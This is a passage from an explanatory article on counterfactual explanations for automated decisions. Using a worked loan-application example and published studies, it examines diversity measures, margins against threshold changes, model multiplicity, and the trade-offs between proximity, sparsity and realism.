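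This defence works well for understanding or contesting a decision, but less well for advice. Karimi and colleagues argue that leaving out the causal model is itself a causal assumption, either that the features don't affect one another or that people can change some and hold the others fixed without extra effort. They prove that acting only on the features a counterfactual changes will, in general, produce that counterfactual only if those features don't affect the rest.

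They also concede that the true causal model is rarely known, and a wrong one can do harm. Suppose the bank assumes that the applicant will pay off 0.25 of debt for every extra 1 of income, but the true figure is 0.10. If the applicant gets the recommended raise of 6.67, their debt falls only to 14.33 and they score 18. Candidate A, which ignores the effect, would have given a score of 22. If the bank knows only that the figure is between 0.10 and 0.25, it can recommend a raise of 8.33, which is enough across that range and still less than A requires.

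## Diversity: how different are the options offered?

Even a bank with a perfect causal model wouldn't know whether a particular applicant could get a raise or had savings to draw on. If the bank offers only candidate A, an applicant on a fixed salary can't use it, although B might have been easy for them. If it offers both, it doesn't have to guess, because the applicant knows their own circumstances and can choose. Barocas and colleagues describe this approach as accepting that a decision maker may never be able to take full account of each person's constraints and preferences.

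An extra option helps only if it suits people who can't use the others. Suppose that 40% of applicants could raise their income by 10, to 50 (option A), that 40% could cut their debt by 5 (option B), and that the two are independent. Offering A alone would help 40% of applicants, and offering both would help 1 − 0.6² = 64%. But if the bank offered an income of 51 alongside A instead, it would still help only 40%, because anyone who can earn 51 can also earn 50.

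Diversity is therefore a property of a set of counterfactuals, not of a single one. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) uses the word differently, to mean how independent the changed features within one counterfactual are of each other. That measure doesn't show whether the person has a choice.

A set can also correct a misleading impression. A alone suggests that the applicant's income was the problem, while A and B together show that changing either income or debt would have been enough. In *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) cite research on medical students in which teaching a complex concept through a single analogy created a high risk of misconceptions.

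### Different values, features and actions

Two counterfactuals can have different values but amount to the same advice. For example, incomes of 50 and 52, with debt unchanged, both require a raise. The difference between A and B is more useful because they change different features.

Counterfactuals that change different features may still not offer a real choice, because one action can change several features. The applicant described earlier, who pays off 0.25 of debt for every extra 1 of income, would reach an income of 46.67 and a debt of 13.33 just by getting a raise. That counterfactual changes two features and A changes one, but both require a raise, so someone who can't get one can use neither. Two counterfactuals can also change the same feature through different actions, as when one lengthens the term of a loan and the other shortens it.

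Laugel and colleagues sort 33 methods by the kind of difference each looks for. Twenty-four look for different values, six for different actions, and four for different trade-offs between criteria such as distance and plausibility (one method belongs to two groups). In their review, changing different features comes up under both values and actions.

A, C and D would be a diverse set by the last of these standards, since A is closest by L1, C is closest by L2, and D is the most plausible. Such a set lets people act on their own priorities without having to state them. But an applicant can't see from the numbers that D resembles more of the bank's approved customers, so they may not realise what they are choosing between. Laugel and colleagues conclude that the differences should be observable. They also doubt the usefulness of the most common approach, which is to look only for different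 values. It can roughly substitute for looking for different actions, and it can help developers debug a model, but they don't see what other need it meets.

### Measuring diversity

The measures in common use nevertheless compare values. The simplest is the average distance between the counterfactuals in a set:

mean pairwise distance = (2 / k(k − 1)) Σi<j d(ci, cj)

The sum covers each pair once, and there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Mothilal and colleagues use this measure to evaluate sets, with separate figures for numerical and categorical features. They also use a count-based version, the average share of features on which two counterfactuals differ:

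count-based diversity = (2 / pk(k − 1)) Σi<j L0(ci, cj)

where p is the number of features.

For the search itself, they use a determinant, a single number calculated from a square grid of values called a matrix. The entry for each pair is

Kij = 1 / (1 + d(ci, cj))

and diversity is det(K). An entry is 1 when two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. With two counterfactuals at distance d, the determinant is

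det(K) = 1 − 1 / (1 + d)²

A and B are 10/10 + 5/4 = 2.25 apart in L1 distance divided by MAD, so their determinant is 1 − 1/3.25² = 0.91. A and C are only 0.88 apart, so their determinant is 0.72. The table adds other sets, including some that contain A twice.

| Set | Mean pairwise distance | Count-based diversity | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
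| A, B | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| A, A, B | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| A, B, D | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The count-based measure gives the pair A and C the same score as the pair A and B, because it ignores the size of the differences. The mean pairwise distance gives a set with two copies of A and one of B the same score as the set of A, B and C. Only the determinant is zero whenever a set contains a duplicate. In practice, Mothilal and colleagues add small random amounts to the diagonal of the matrix to avoid numerical problems.

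The determinant is harder to compare across studies. With this distance, adding an option can never raise it, so a larger set tends to score lower even when the new option is useful. It also depends on whether the distance sums or averages the differences across features. *GradCFA* (2026), a method for neural networks, sums them, as in the table. Mothilal and colleagues' distance averages them, which would lower the determinant for A and B from 0.91 to 0.78. If the bank recorded 20 features and A and B still differed on only two, averaging would give 0.19, although the applicant would have the same choice.

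The determinant also levels off as distance grows. Two counterfactuals score 0.97 at a distance of 5, 0.99 at 10 and 0.998 at 20, so large differences in spread can barely change the score. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) compared DiCE with their own method, which makes every counterfactual obey rules that hold in the data, such as that nobody under 17 has a doctorate. Each method produced five counterfactuals per case. The table shows the two of their four datasets where the mean distance fell most. Adult income is the 1994 census data that Mothilal and colleagues also used.

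| Dataset | Method | Determinant | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | DiCE | 0.976 | 21.7 |
| | With rules | 0.959 | 16.1 |
| New York housing | DiCE | 0.979 | 38.6 |
| | With rules | 0.913 | 21.4 |

On the Adult income data, the rules lowered the determinant by less than 2% but the mean distance by 26%. On the housing data, the reductions were 7% and 45%. Asael and colleagues call the loss of diversity modest, which fits the determinant better than the distances. The lost spread may not have been very useful, though. Once options are clearly different, moving them further apart does little for the person choosing between them. Also, all of DiCE's counterfactuals for the Adult income data, and 97% of those for the housing data, broke at least one rule.

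### How distance limits diversity

Counterfactuals that all lie close to the original case must also lie close to one another. For any two of them,

d(ci, cj) ≤ d(ci, x) + d(x, cj)

This is the triangle inequality. It means that going directly from one counterfactual to another is never longer than going by way of the original case. If we add up the inequality over all pairs, each counterfactual's distance from x appears k − 1 times:

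Σi<j d(ci, cj) ≤ (k − 1) Σi d(ci, x)

Dividing both sides by the number of pairs gives

mean pairwise distance ≤ 2 × mean distance from the original case

A and B reach this bound. Their distances from the original case are 1.00 and 1.25, with a mean of 1.125, and they are 2.25 apart, twice the mean. A and C have a mean distance of 1.05, so they could be up to 2.10 apart, but they are only 0.88 apart.

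Under this bound, a very close set can't be very diverse. If two counterfactuals are on average 0.1 from the original case, they can be at most 0.2 apart, and their determinant can be at most 0.31. To get a pair more than 2.25 apart, the loan applicant would have to accept a mean distance above 1.125.

The bound doesn't mean that every gain in diversity requires more distance, because most sets fall short of it. Suppose the bank offers B together with an income of 42 and a debt of 11, which also scores 20. The mean distance is 1.225, and the two options are only 0.45 apart. Replacing the new option with A lowers the mean distance to 1.125 and raises the distance between the options to 2.25.

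When diversity increases the mean distance, the increase can be small. The closest possible pair under L1 is two copies of A, with a mean distance of 1.00 and no diversity. Replacing one copy with B adds only 0.125 to the mean distance.

A and B reach the bound because they change different features, and L1 adds up changes feature by feature. Any set of counterfactuals in which no two change the same feature also reaches it. With L2, the bound is still 2.25, but A and B are only 1.60 apart. Two counterfactuals reach the L2 bound only if they move in exactly opposite directions from the original case.

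The same argument works for sparsity. If two counterfactuals differ on a feature, at least one of them must have changed it, so

L0(ci, cj) ≤ L0(ci, x) + L0(cj, x)

Averaging over all pairs and dividing by the number of features gives

count-based diversity ≤ 2 × (1 − sparsity)

where sparsity is the average share of features left unchanged. A and B have a sparsity of 0.5 and a count-based diversity of 1, so they reach this bound as well. With 20 features, two counterfactuals that each change one feature have a sparsity of 0.95 and can't score above 0.10 for count-based diversity. That low score is compatible with a real choice between two entirely different changes.

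*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* describes a way to build sets like {A, B} directly. In the loan example it would work as follows:

1. Find the closest counterfactual, A, which changes income.
2. Forbid changes to income and search again. The result is B.
3. Try to forbid changes to debt as well. No valid counterfactual remains, so drop this last restriction.
4. Search once more. The result is B again, so stop.

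The method determines how many options to return, and the number of features limits how many can be completely different. For categorical features, it excludes only the category already used, so a later option can change the same feature to another category.

Restarting an ordinary search from random points is simpler but less reliable. With a linear model, the formula that Wachter and colleagues minimise has only one minimum for any given weight, so every restart leads to the same counterfactual. *DCFO* (Amico, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), which explains why the Local Outlier Factor marks a case as unusual, divides the possible inputs into regions and takes one counterfactual from each. This rules out exact duplicates, but options in neighbouring regions may still be similar.

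### What happens in experiments

Mothilal and colleagues' validity experiments also show how much rewarding diversity increases the variety of the counterfactuals found. They asked for up to ten counterfactuals per case and minimised a weighted formula that includes the determinant. For neural networks, they compared this method with two baselines. One repeated a search for a single counterfactual from random starting points, and the other used the same formula without the determinant.

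Their method achieved nearly 100% validity and also produced more varied sets than the baselines. On data from LendingClub, an online lender, its mean pairwise distance for numerical features was up to eleven times that of the baselines when they requested ten counterfactuals. The baselines' options hardly differed on categorical features, either for this dataset or for the census data. The search maximised the determinant and the evaluation used pairwise distances, so the method did well on a measure it hadn't directly optimised. However, the ratio of eleven may partly reflect how similar the baselines' options were.

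The more diverse sets were also further from the original cases. For categorical features, their proximity score was at most about 30% lower than the baselines' score. The comparison with the version that lacked a diversity term is the best evidence that diversity caused this, because the two versions were otherwise identical.

The trade-off doesn't always appear, although Mothilal and colleagues call it inherent. In another of their experiments, they compared their method with the one that forbids earlier changes, using linear models. Their method gave more diverse sets on every dataset, and its sets were also closer and sparser on the census and LendingClub data. The comparison covers only cases where the other method returned as many counterfactuals as they requested. For bail decisions in the COMPAS data, that method never found more than four.

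They also tested whether a set would help someone guess the model's other decisions. In place of people, they used a simple classifier that gives each new case the same decision as its nearest known example. With only the original case and at most ten counterfactuals as examples, it predicted the model's decisions on nearby cases about as accurately as LIME, which fits a simple linear model to 5,000 samples. People may not generalise this way, so the test measures how much information a set contains, not how much a reader would learn from it.

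In *DiPACE*, Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025) tested a similar formula on heart disease and credit approval data, adding and removing parts of it. The table shows the determinant and the average distance from the original case before and after they added the diversity term.

| Other goals | Heart: determinant | Heart: distance | Credit: determinant | Credit: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.61 → 0.87 | 0.19 → 0.15 | 0.79 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.17 |
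| Distance, plausibility | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.32 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.91 | 0.22 → 0.17 |
| Distance, sparsity | 0.70 → 0.92 | 0.18 → 0.47 | 0.01 → 0.95 | 0.09 → 0.27 |
| All three | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.43 → 0.36 | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.22 → 0.18 |

Distance rose in four of the eight comparisons and fell in the other four. The largest increases came where the search had optimized only for small, sparse changes. For credit approval, that search had returned near-duplicates, with a determinant of 0.01, so more varied options had to be further from the original input.

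Where adding diversity shortened the distance, the earlier search had probably stopped before finding the best solution. If a search always found the best solution, adding a goal could never improve the combined score on the others. The scores also seem to come from a single case in each dataset, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. *ExDBSCAN* (2026), which explains how a clustering algorithm has grouped a case, also had the highest diversity in its comparison and better proximity than the baselines.

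### Variety among options nobody can use

Diverse options are of little use if they aren't feasible. In the credit example, Sanderson and colleagues first let every feature change, and all five counterfactuals altered the applicant's record of past defaults. They then held that record fixed along with sex, ethnicity and citizenship, allowed age and years of employment only to rise, and capped income. The determinant fell from 0.93 to 0.16. For heart disease, similar limits reduced it from 0.95 to 0.75.

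Much of the original variety in the credit example therefore came from changes the applicant couldn't make. Even with the limits in place, the options weren't much use. The rule for age allowed any increase, so although the applicant was 23, two of the five counterfactuals described someone aged 50.8 with the same debt and in the same industry, and another described someone aged 69.

*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* tested eight algorithms on 140 datasets and found that making counterfactuals more plausible often made them less diverse too, especially where strong relationships between features prevented very different changes. A low diversity score may therefore mean either that the search was poor or that the person has few real options. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to apply the feasibility limits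 before measuring diversity.

### How many options to show

A long list of options can make choosing harder, an effect psychologists call choice overload. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) criticizes methods that generate a large set and leave the user to pick from it for this reason, and proposes selecting one counterfactual for the user instead. But this brings back the original problem, because the program still has no information about what the person can change.

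In a laboratory study with 112 participants, *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (Bove, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of a loan decision. People who saw several counterfactuals understood the decision better and were more satisfied than people who saw one. The researchers had worried that several might confuse non-experts, and they also tested an interface that helped users compare the counterfactuals. The result is a good reason to offer a few options rather than one, but it doesn't show how many would be too many.

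Extra options seem to take more effort to consider. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) studied a different task, in which 48 participants saw either one analysis of some data or several alternatives. Those who saw alternatives spent longer and reported a higher mental load, but their beliefs also ended up closer to the median result of all the analyses.

The benefit of each new option usually shrinks as the set grows. If each option independently suits 40% of applicants, three options would help 78% of them, five would help 92% and ten would help 99%. Real options are rarely independent, and Laugel and colleagues note that with many methods, asking for more counterfactuals eventually produces redundant ones. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* tested sets of one to 30 options in a simulation with 100 people from the census data. As few as three options satisfied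 a large fraction of the simulated users. The researchers stopped at 30 because they thought people would struggle to evaluate more.

Choice overload is therefore a strong objection to showing 10 or 20 counterfactuals at once, but a weak one to showing two or three that call for different actions. A bank could also make each option more informative by giving a range, such as telling the loan applicant that any income of at least 50 would be enough if debt were no more than 15. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that 252 people understood a loan model better from ranges than from single points. A range around A still wouldn't help someone on a fixed salary, who would need a separate option based on debt.

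Barocas and colleagues suggest combining a diverse set with an interactive tool. The applicant could start from A and B, pick the one that looked more manageable, and try out changes to it. They would see only a few options at first and could explore others without telling the bank why the first ones didn't suit them.

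## Why small changes conflict with realistic and lasting ones

An applicant who picks candidate A from the bank's list may need a year to earn the extra money. If the bank raises its threshold from 20 to 25 in the meantime, the applicant will be turned down again. B and C would fail too, since they also score exactly 20, but D scores 44 and would still qualify for the loan.

### The nearest counterfactual has no margin

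A, B and C share this weakness because each is the smallest change of its kind. Suppose the score is continuous, meaning that it never jumps when a feature changes slightly. The original case x scores below the threshold t. Take any valid c that scores above t. Somewhere on the straight line from x to c, the score must equal t exactly, at a point

c′ = x + α(c − x), with 0 < α < 1

This point is also valid, and under L1 or L2 it is only α times as far from x as c is, so c was not the nearest counterfactual. The nearest one always scores exactly t, so any rise in the threshold makes it invalid.

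Models whose scores jump are a partial exception. A decision tree might give everyone who earns at least 50 a score of 44, and candidate A would then still be approved at a threshold of 25. But it would still be at the edge of its region, and a retrained tree that split at 52 would reject it. Features that come in whole steps, such as the number of credit cards, can also happen to leave a small margin.

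The conflict is between margin and distance. Sparsity doesn't cause it. L0 ignores the size of a change, so a sparse counterfactual can have an arbitrarily large margin.

The distance a margin adds depends on how far the threshold may move. Suppose next year's threshold follows a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, and the applicant changes only their income.

| Income | L1 distance | Chance of approval next year |
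|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 55 | 1.5 | 84% |
| 60 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 65 | 2.5 | 99.9% |

An applicant who reaches an income of exactly 50 has an even chance of approval. The first extra 5 of income raises that chance by 34 percentage points and the last extra 5 raises it by 2, so a moderate margin above 50 removes most of the risk of rejection.

A bank could also remove the risk by promising to honour the counterfactual for a set period, as Wachter and colleagues suggested. Someone checking their file for a mistake doesn't need a margin, because they are asking about a decision the present model has already made.

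### Aiming at a boundary that nobody has located

A margin also matters when the threshold is fixed but whoever writes the counterfactual doesn't know exactly where it is, as with the language models that Mayne and colleagues tested. The models' counterfactuals usually overshot, and asking for the smallest change cut validity on the income data to 36%.

Across all datasets, the models found the nearest counterfactual in only 2.9% of cases without the request for a minimal change and 14.9% with it. No model exceeded 32% on any dataset. When the minimal counterfactuals were valid, they were very close to the nearest possible ones. OpenAI's o3 overshot by only 1% to 2% of the dataset's span, but only around 40% of its counterfactuals on the income data were valid.

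If an explainer aimed straight at the boundary and was equally likely to guess too high or too low, it would be right about half the time. The models' average of 36% suggests that they tended to choose changes that were too small.

The result didn't depend on the measure of distance. Mayne and colleagues repeated the test with one model, Llama 3.3 70B, on house prices, using L1, L2 and a distance based on the meaning of the text. Validity was 100% without the request for a minimal change and between 12% and 15% with it. Twenty rewordings of the request made little difference either.

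The stronger models failed even though they could do the arithmetic. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, the three reasoning models chose correctly in at least 98% of trials. In the 30 reasoning traces that the researchers read from DeepSeek-R1 70B's attempts at minimal counterfactuals, the model calculated distances correctly but never tried to predict its own decision on the revised input. It often wrote as if another model were making the decision. Explicit instructions to predict its own decision raised its validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and its valid counterfactuals were slightly further from the original inputs.

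Newer models may predict their own decision boundaries more accurately, but the datasets had at most four features, which made the task about as easy as it could be. An ordinary search program avoids the difficulty because it can query the model as often as needed.

### When several models fit the data

Retraining can change more than the threshold. Suppose most refused applicants cluster around an income of 40 and a debt of 15, like the one in the example, and approved applicants cluster around 60 and 8. The bank's rule separates the two clusters, but so would a rule that approves any income of at least 50, or one that approves any debt of at most 11. The three rules are an example of model multiplicity, because they are about equally accurate on past applicants and give different decisions only for people between the clusters, where there is hardly any data.

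| Counterfactual | Income | Debt | L1 distance | Present rule | Income rule | Debt rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 15 | 1.00 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| B | 40 | 10 | 1.25 | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| C | 46.1 | 13.05 | 1.10 | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Large raise | 74 | 15 | 3.40 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Both changes | 50 | 11 | 2.00 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
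| D | 60 | 8 | 3.75 | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The large raise scores 44 under the present rule, the same as D, but it fails the debt rule. So a change that passes one model by a wide margin can still fail another. A distance of 1.00 is enough to meet any one of the three rules, but meeting all three takes 2.00. D also meets all three, but at almost twice that distance.

Pawelczyk and colleagues call the extra effort needed to satisfy a second model the "cost of negative surprise". They prove an upper limit on the average effort needed to satisfy both models. This limit rises with the average difference between the two models' scores for people rejected by at least one of them. Two models with the same overall accuracy can still give those people very different scores.

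They also tested how often counterfactuals remain valid when the model changes, using two credit datasets. Give Me Some Credit has ten features, and they held age and number of dependants fixed. HELOC has 23 features and covers 8,291 American homeowners who applied for credit against their homes. They generated counterfactuals for one model, either linear or a random forest, then checked them against other models of both types with similar error rates.

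Two of the methods they compared, Growing Spheres and the integer programme of Ustun and colleagues, look for small changes. The third, their own, uses a variational autoencoder to search among cases like those in the data. Its counterfactuals remained valid under the new model more often than the others in almost every comparison. The exception was on HELOC, when the counterfactuals came from a random forest and the new model was linear. The autoencoder's counterfactuals also required larger percentile shifts on both datasets, whether measured by the total or the largest single shift.

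This supports the claim that realistic counterfactuals last longer, but it doesn't show that realism is the reason. The surviving counterfactuals were also further from the original input, and in the loan example, distance alone is enough for a counterfactual to survive a higher threshold. A fairer test would compare realistic and unrealistic counterfactuals at the same distance.

There are reasons to expect realism to help in its own right. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, consider a model drawn at random from all those that fit the data well. Let μ be the average score that these models give a counterfactual and σ the standard deviation of their scores. If μ is above the threshold t, a standard inequality gives

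chance of approval ≥ 1 − σ² / (σ² + (μ − t)²)

At the boundary, where μ = t, the guarantee is zero. It is 50% when the margin μ − t equals one standard deviation, 80% at two and 90% at three. A counterfactual can therefore be made safer by increasing the margin or by moving to where the models agree more. If the models agree more where data are plentiful, a realistic counterfactual needs a smaller margin.

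Tan and colleagues tested that assumption on four datasets with seven types of classifier. On HELOC, the seven had accuracies between 69.6% and 72.0%, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer one. Disagreement was 1.6 to 2.0 times as high in the sparsest fifth of cases as in the densest fifth. But the rank correlation between sparsity and disagreement was only 0.19 to 0.24, so density is a weak guide to whether a particular counterfactual will last.

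Their method trains a neural network to move each case towards the desired class, with a penalty for ending up where data are sparse. They measured validity as the average share of the seven classifiers that gave the desired decision. Without the density penalty, validity fell on all four datasets. It fell most clearly on a small dataset of blood donors, from 0.66 to 0.50, while on HELOC and the Adult census data the drop was smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison leaves out distance, so here too the penalty may have helped partly by pushing counterfactuals further from the original cases.

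### Trading distance for validity

The same researchers tested how distance and validity are related by trying five weights for each in their formula on Adult, COMPAS and HELOC, keeping the other settings fixed. On all three datasets, a higher weight on distance gave closer counterfactuals and usually lower validity across the seven classifiers. A higher weight on validity usually raised validity and gave more distant counterfactuals. Changing the weight on density had less effect than changing either of the other two.

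With an intermediate weight on distance, the method kept most of the gain in validity and avoided the largest increases in distance. In the loan example, this corresponds to suggesting a moderate raise.

These results show the effect of changing priorities within a single method. Comparisons between methods can hide the trade-off, because some methods are better overall. The table compares the new method with BetaRCE, which moves existing counterfactuals to places where they are more likely to remain valid if the model changes.

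| Dataset | BetaRCE: distance | BetaRCE: validity | New method: distance | New method: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2.61 | 0.75 | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| COMPAS | 1.41 | 0.59 | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| HELOC | 1.64 | 0.77 | 1.81 | 0.76 |

On Adult and COMPAS, the new method's counterfactuals were closer than BetaRCE's and had higher validity, so BetaRCE's extra distance was not necessary for the validity it achieved. Tan and colleagues had to adapt BetaRCE for the test because its designers intended it for mild changes to a single model. A bank whose counterfactuals are both distant and fragile should try a better search method before concluding that it has to choose between closeness and robustness.

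### What realism adds to the distance

Realism conflicts with proximity for a different reason, which has nothing to do with the model changing. A search that accepts only plausible counterfactuals chooses from a smaller set, and the closest member of a smaller set can't be closer than the closest member of the full one:

min d(x, c) over valid and plausible c ≥ min d(x, c) over valid c

The same holds for any other requirement, such as actionability or approval by several models. The inequality does not determine the size of the difference. That depends on where the data lie, as three versions of the loan example show.

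| Where applicants are found | Nearest plausible counterfactual | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Many earn 50 and owe 15 | Income 50, debt 15 (A) | 1.00 |
| All along the line from the original case to D | Income 45.9, debt 12.9 | 1.10 |
| Only near the original case and near D | Income 60, debt 8 (D) | 3.75 |

In the first version, the closest counterfactual is already plausible, so requiring realism doesn't make the change any larger. In the second, it makes the change 10% larger. In the third, no one is near the decision boundary, so the applicant has to cross the whole gap to reach a realistic counterfactual.

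The second version also shows that a realistic counterfactual may not last. An income of 45.9 and a debt of 12.9 are typical of the data, but they give a score of only 20, which would fail if the threshold rose to 25. D is both realistic and lasting because the approved cluster happens to be far from the boundary.

### Is a realistic counterfactual less than twice as far away?

Pawelczyk and colleagues state in their first proposition that a counterfactual with data support is less than twice as far away as the nearest one. This bound does not hold in general, since D is 3.75 times as far away as A.

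The proof uses the triangle inequality. Call the nearest valid point c*, and let p be the point nearest to c* among those that the data support. The steps are:

1. The original case x is a real case, so it has data support too.
2. Since p is the supported point nearest to c*, it is at least as close to c* as x is: d(c*, p) ≤ d(c*, x).
3. By the triangle inequality, d(x, p) ≤ d(x, c*) + d(c*, p).
4. Together, these give d(x, p) ≤ 2 d(x, c*).

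Strictly, this shows only that p is at most twice as far away, rather than less than twice as far. More seriously, the proof assumes in its first line that p is valid, as any counterfactual must be, and never establishes this.

In the version of the loan example with two clusters, p isn't valid, and the nearest valid point is A. A is 1.00 from the original case and 10/10 + 7/4 = 2.75 from D, so the supported point nearest to A is the original case, which the bank refuses. The inequality holds because the original case is at distance zero from itself, but it gives no information about D.

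No other fixed multiple would work either. If the approved cluster were at an income of 160 instead of 60, A would be just as close as before, but the nearest plausible counterfactual would be 13.75 away.

The argument holds if we also assume that some valid and supported point is at least as close to c* as x is. Suppose a few approved applicants earn 50 and owe 12.5. They are 0.63 from A, which is less than 1.00, and 1.63 from the original case, which is within the limit. The factor of two therefore holds when approved applicants are near the boundary, but can fail when they aren't. The paper's other claim, that requiring data support never brings the nearest counterfactual closer, follows from the constraint argument and doesn't need this proof. The paper also predicts a larger difference in practice than its limit suggests, but it attributes this to the trained autoencoder being imperfect,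 not to the possibility that p is invalid.

### How sparse changes break correlations

Sparse counterfactuals are especially likely to be unrealistic, because features tend to vary together. Take the version of the loan example in which applicants lie along the line from the original case to D. On that line, each extra 1 of income goes with 0.35 less debt:

typical debt = 29 − 0.35 × income

Suppose people's debts vary around this line with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who earns 50 typically owes 11.5, so A's debt of 15 is 3.5 standard deviations above what is typical. B's debt of 10 is 5 standard deviations below what is typical for an income of 40. C changes both features and is 0.2 standard deviations from the line. Changing only one feature moves the applicant away from the people in the model's training data, even though A's income and debt are each common on their own.

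A case from the Give Me Some Credit dataset shows how odd the result can be. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe a 36-year-old whom a model had refused. The person had made three payments 30 to 59 days late, none 60 to 89 days late and four more than 90 days late. The integer programme changed only two features. It cut the number of payments 30 to 59 days late from three to two and raised the number 60 to 89 days late from none to two. The second change would require the person to pay less punctually. Growing Spheres made small changes to all eight alterable features and set the number of property loans to −0.13, which is impossible.

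Their own method set all three counts of late payments to zero and raised monthly income from $2,700 to $2,754. The advice is consistent, because someone who starts paying on time would probably lower all three counts at once. But it is much more demanding, and the applicant can't undo late payments already on record, so it is more useful as a description of a successful applicant than as a plan for this one.

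NICE, a method by Brughmans and colleagues, builds counterfactuals by copying values from a real case. Its simplest version copies the whole case, which preserves the correlations between that person's values. If the nearest approved applicant is D, the sparsity version stops after copying D's income of 60 and leaves the debt at 15, so the result combines two people's values. Across 40 datasets, the researchers found a trade-off between plausibility and either proximity or sparsity, and they let the user choose which of the three to favour.

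The conflict is weaker when features are nearly independent, because there is little correlation to break. It also matters less to someone who only wants to understand the decision.

### Does the conflict lie in the model?

The discussion so far takes the model as given, but one could also fault the model for approving unrealistic cases. The bank has hardly any evidence about people who earn 50 and owe 15, and its rule approves them only because a straight line has to pass somewhere between the two clusters.

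Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, therefore change how the model learns. During training, their procedure repeatedly searches for counterfactuals to the current model and compares each with a real member of the desired class. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = score of the counterfactual − score of the real case

The penalty compares the model's scores for the desired class on the counterfactual and on a real case, and the model can reduce it only by lowering the first score or raising the second. Unrealistic inputs gradually stop being valid, so later searches have to end at more realistic ones. The procedure also uses half-finished counterfactuals as adversarial examples, which teaches the model not to change its decision because of these small alterations. It leaves out the penalty for features that people can't change, such as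 age, which should make the model rely on them less.

This doesn't refute the constraint argument, which compares counterfactuals for one fixed model. Training can also narrow the gap without helping anyone. If the bank raised its threshold to 44, the nearest counterfactual would be an income of 74, at a distance of 3.40, and D would still be at 3.75. Realism would then add only 10% to the distance, but the applicant would have lost A, B and C.

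The experiments compared the new procedure with ordinary training of the same kind of neural network on nine datasets. On seven of them, the new procedure produced counterfactuals significantly closer to real members of the desired class. When age or another chosen feature was held fixed, the average distance from the original input fell on seven datasets and by 18% overall. When every feature was free to change, it fell on only four and rose by 2% overall, although the paper's appendix describes this as a fall for most datasets. The table shows the four real tabular datasets.

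| Dataset | Distance to real cases | Distance from original, all features free | Distance from original, age fixed | Validity, age fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.2% | +4.6% | −4.0% | 0.99 → 0.70 |
| California housing | −10.7% | +33.0% | −44.2% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Credit card default | −10.1% | −27.4% | +18.2% | 1.00 → 0.74 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −10.7% | +22.4% | −66.0% | 1.00 → 0.97 |

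None of the changes in distance for Adult was statistically significant. The California result with age fixed is the most encouraging, because the counterfactuals came much closer to the original cases and all of them still worked. When age was free to change, the California counterfactuals were more realistic but a third further away, which is the usual conflict.

It isn't clear why the distances fell where they did. Reduced reliance on age doesn't seem to explain it. On the credit card data, the new model ignored age altogether, yet the distance with age fixed rose. On Give Me Some Credit, the new model relied on age more than the ordinary model did, yet that distance fell by two thirds. The new model was also noticeably less accurate on that dataset, while accuracy on the others hardly changed.

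The search method may partly explain this, because it favoured inputs that the model associates strongly with the desired class as well as small changes. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that, for the ordinary models, such searches often made large changes without reaching a realistic input. Better training could make those changes smaller even if the nearest counterfactual had moved further from the original input. They themselves write that more plausible counterfactuals inevitably require larger changes.

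The average distance also includes only valid counterfactuals, so it can fall because more searches fail. Suppose two applicants need changes of 1 and 5 under the old model. If the new model requires a change of 1.2 from the first and yields no counterfactual for the second, the average falls from 3 to 1.2, although neither applicant is better off. With a feature fixed, validity fell on four of the nine datasets and rose on two. Changes in validity can't explain the California result, but they may affect the Adult result, where 30% of searches failed under the new model and 1% under the old.

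The researchers reply that they stopped every search after the same number of steps, so a longer search would find more valid counterfactuals. They add that a valid counterfactual is of little use if nobody could manage the changes it requires. Both points are fair, but until someone runs the longer searches, a bank can't tell whether the people left without a counterfactual have only difficult options or none.

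## Ways of optimising the properties together

A bank that wants its counterfactuals to be close, sparse and realistic has to decide how much of one property to give up for another. The table gives the four loan candidates' scores on three criteria, and lower is better on each. The last column is a rough measure of plausibility: the L1 distance, divided by MAD, to the centre of the approved cluster.

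| Candidate | L2 distance from the original | Features changed | L1 distance from the approved centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1 | 2.75 |
| B | 1.25 | 1 | 2.50 |
| C | 0.78 | 2 | 2.65 |
| D | 2.66 | 2 | 0 |

A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. All four candidates are Pareto-optimal. C is the closest to the original and D is the closest to the centre, so no other candidate can match either of them on every criterion. A and B each change fewer features than C and D, so neither C nor D can rule them out. A and B don't rule each other out either, because A is closer to the original and B is closer to the centre.

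To pick one, the bank could add up the scores:

total = distance from the original + a × features changed + b × distance from the centre

| a | b | A | B | C | D | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 2.66 | C |
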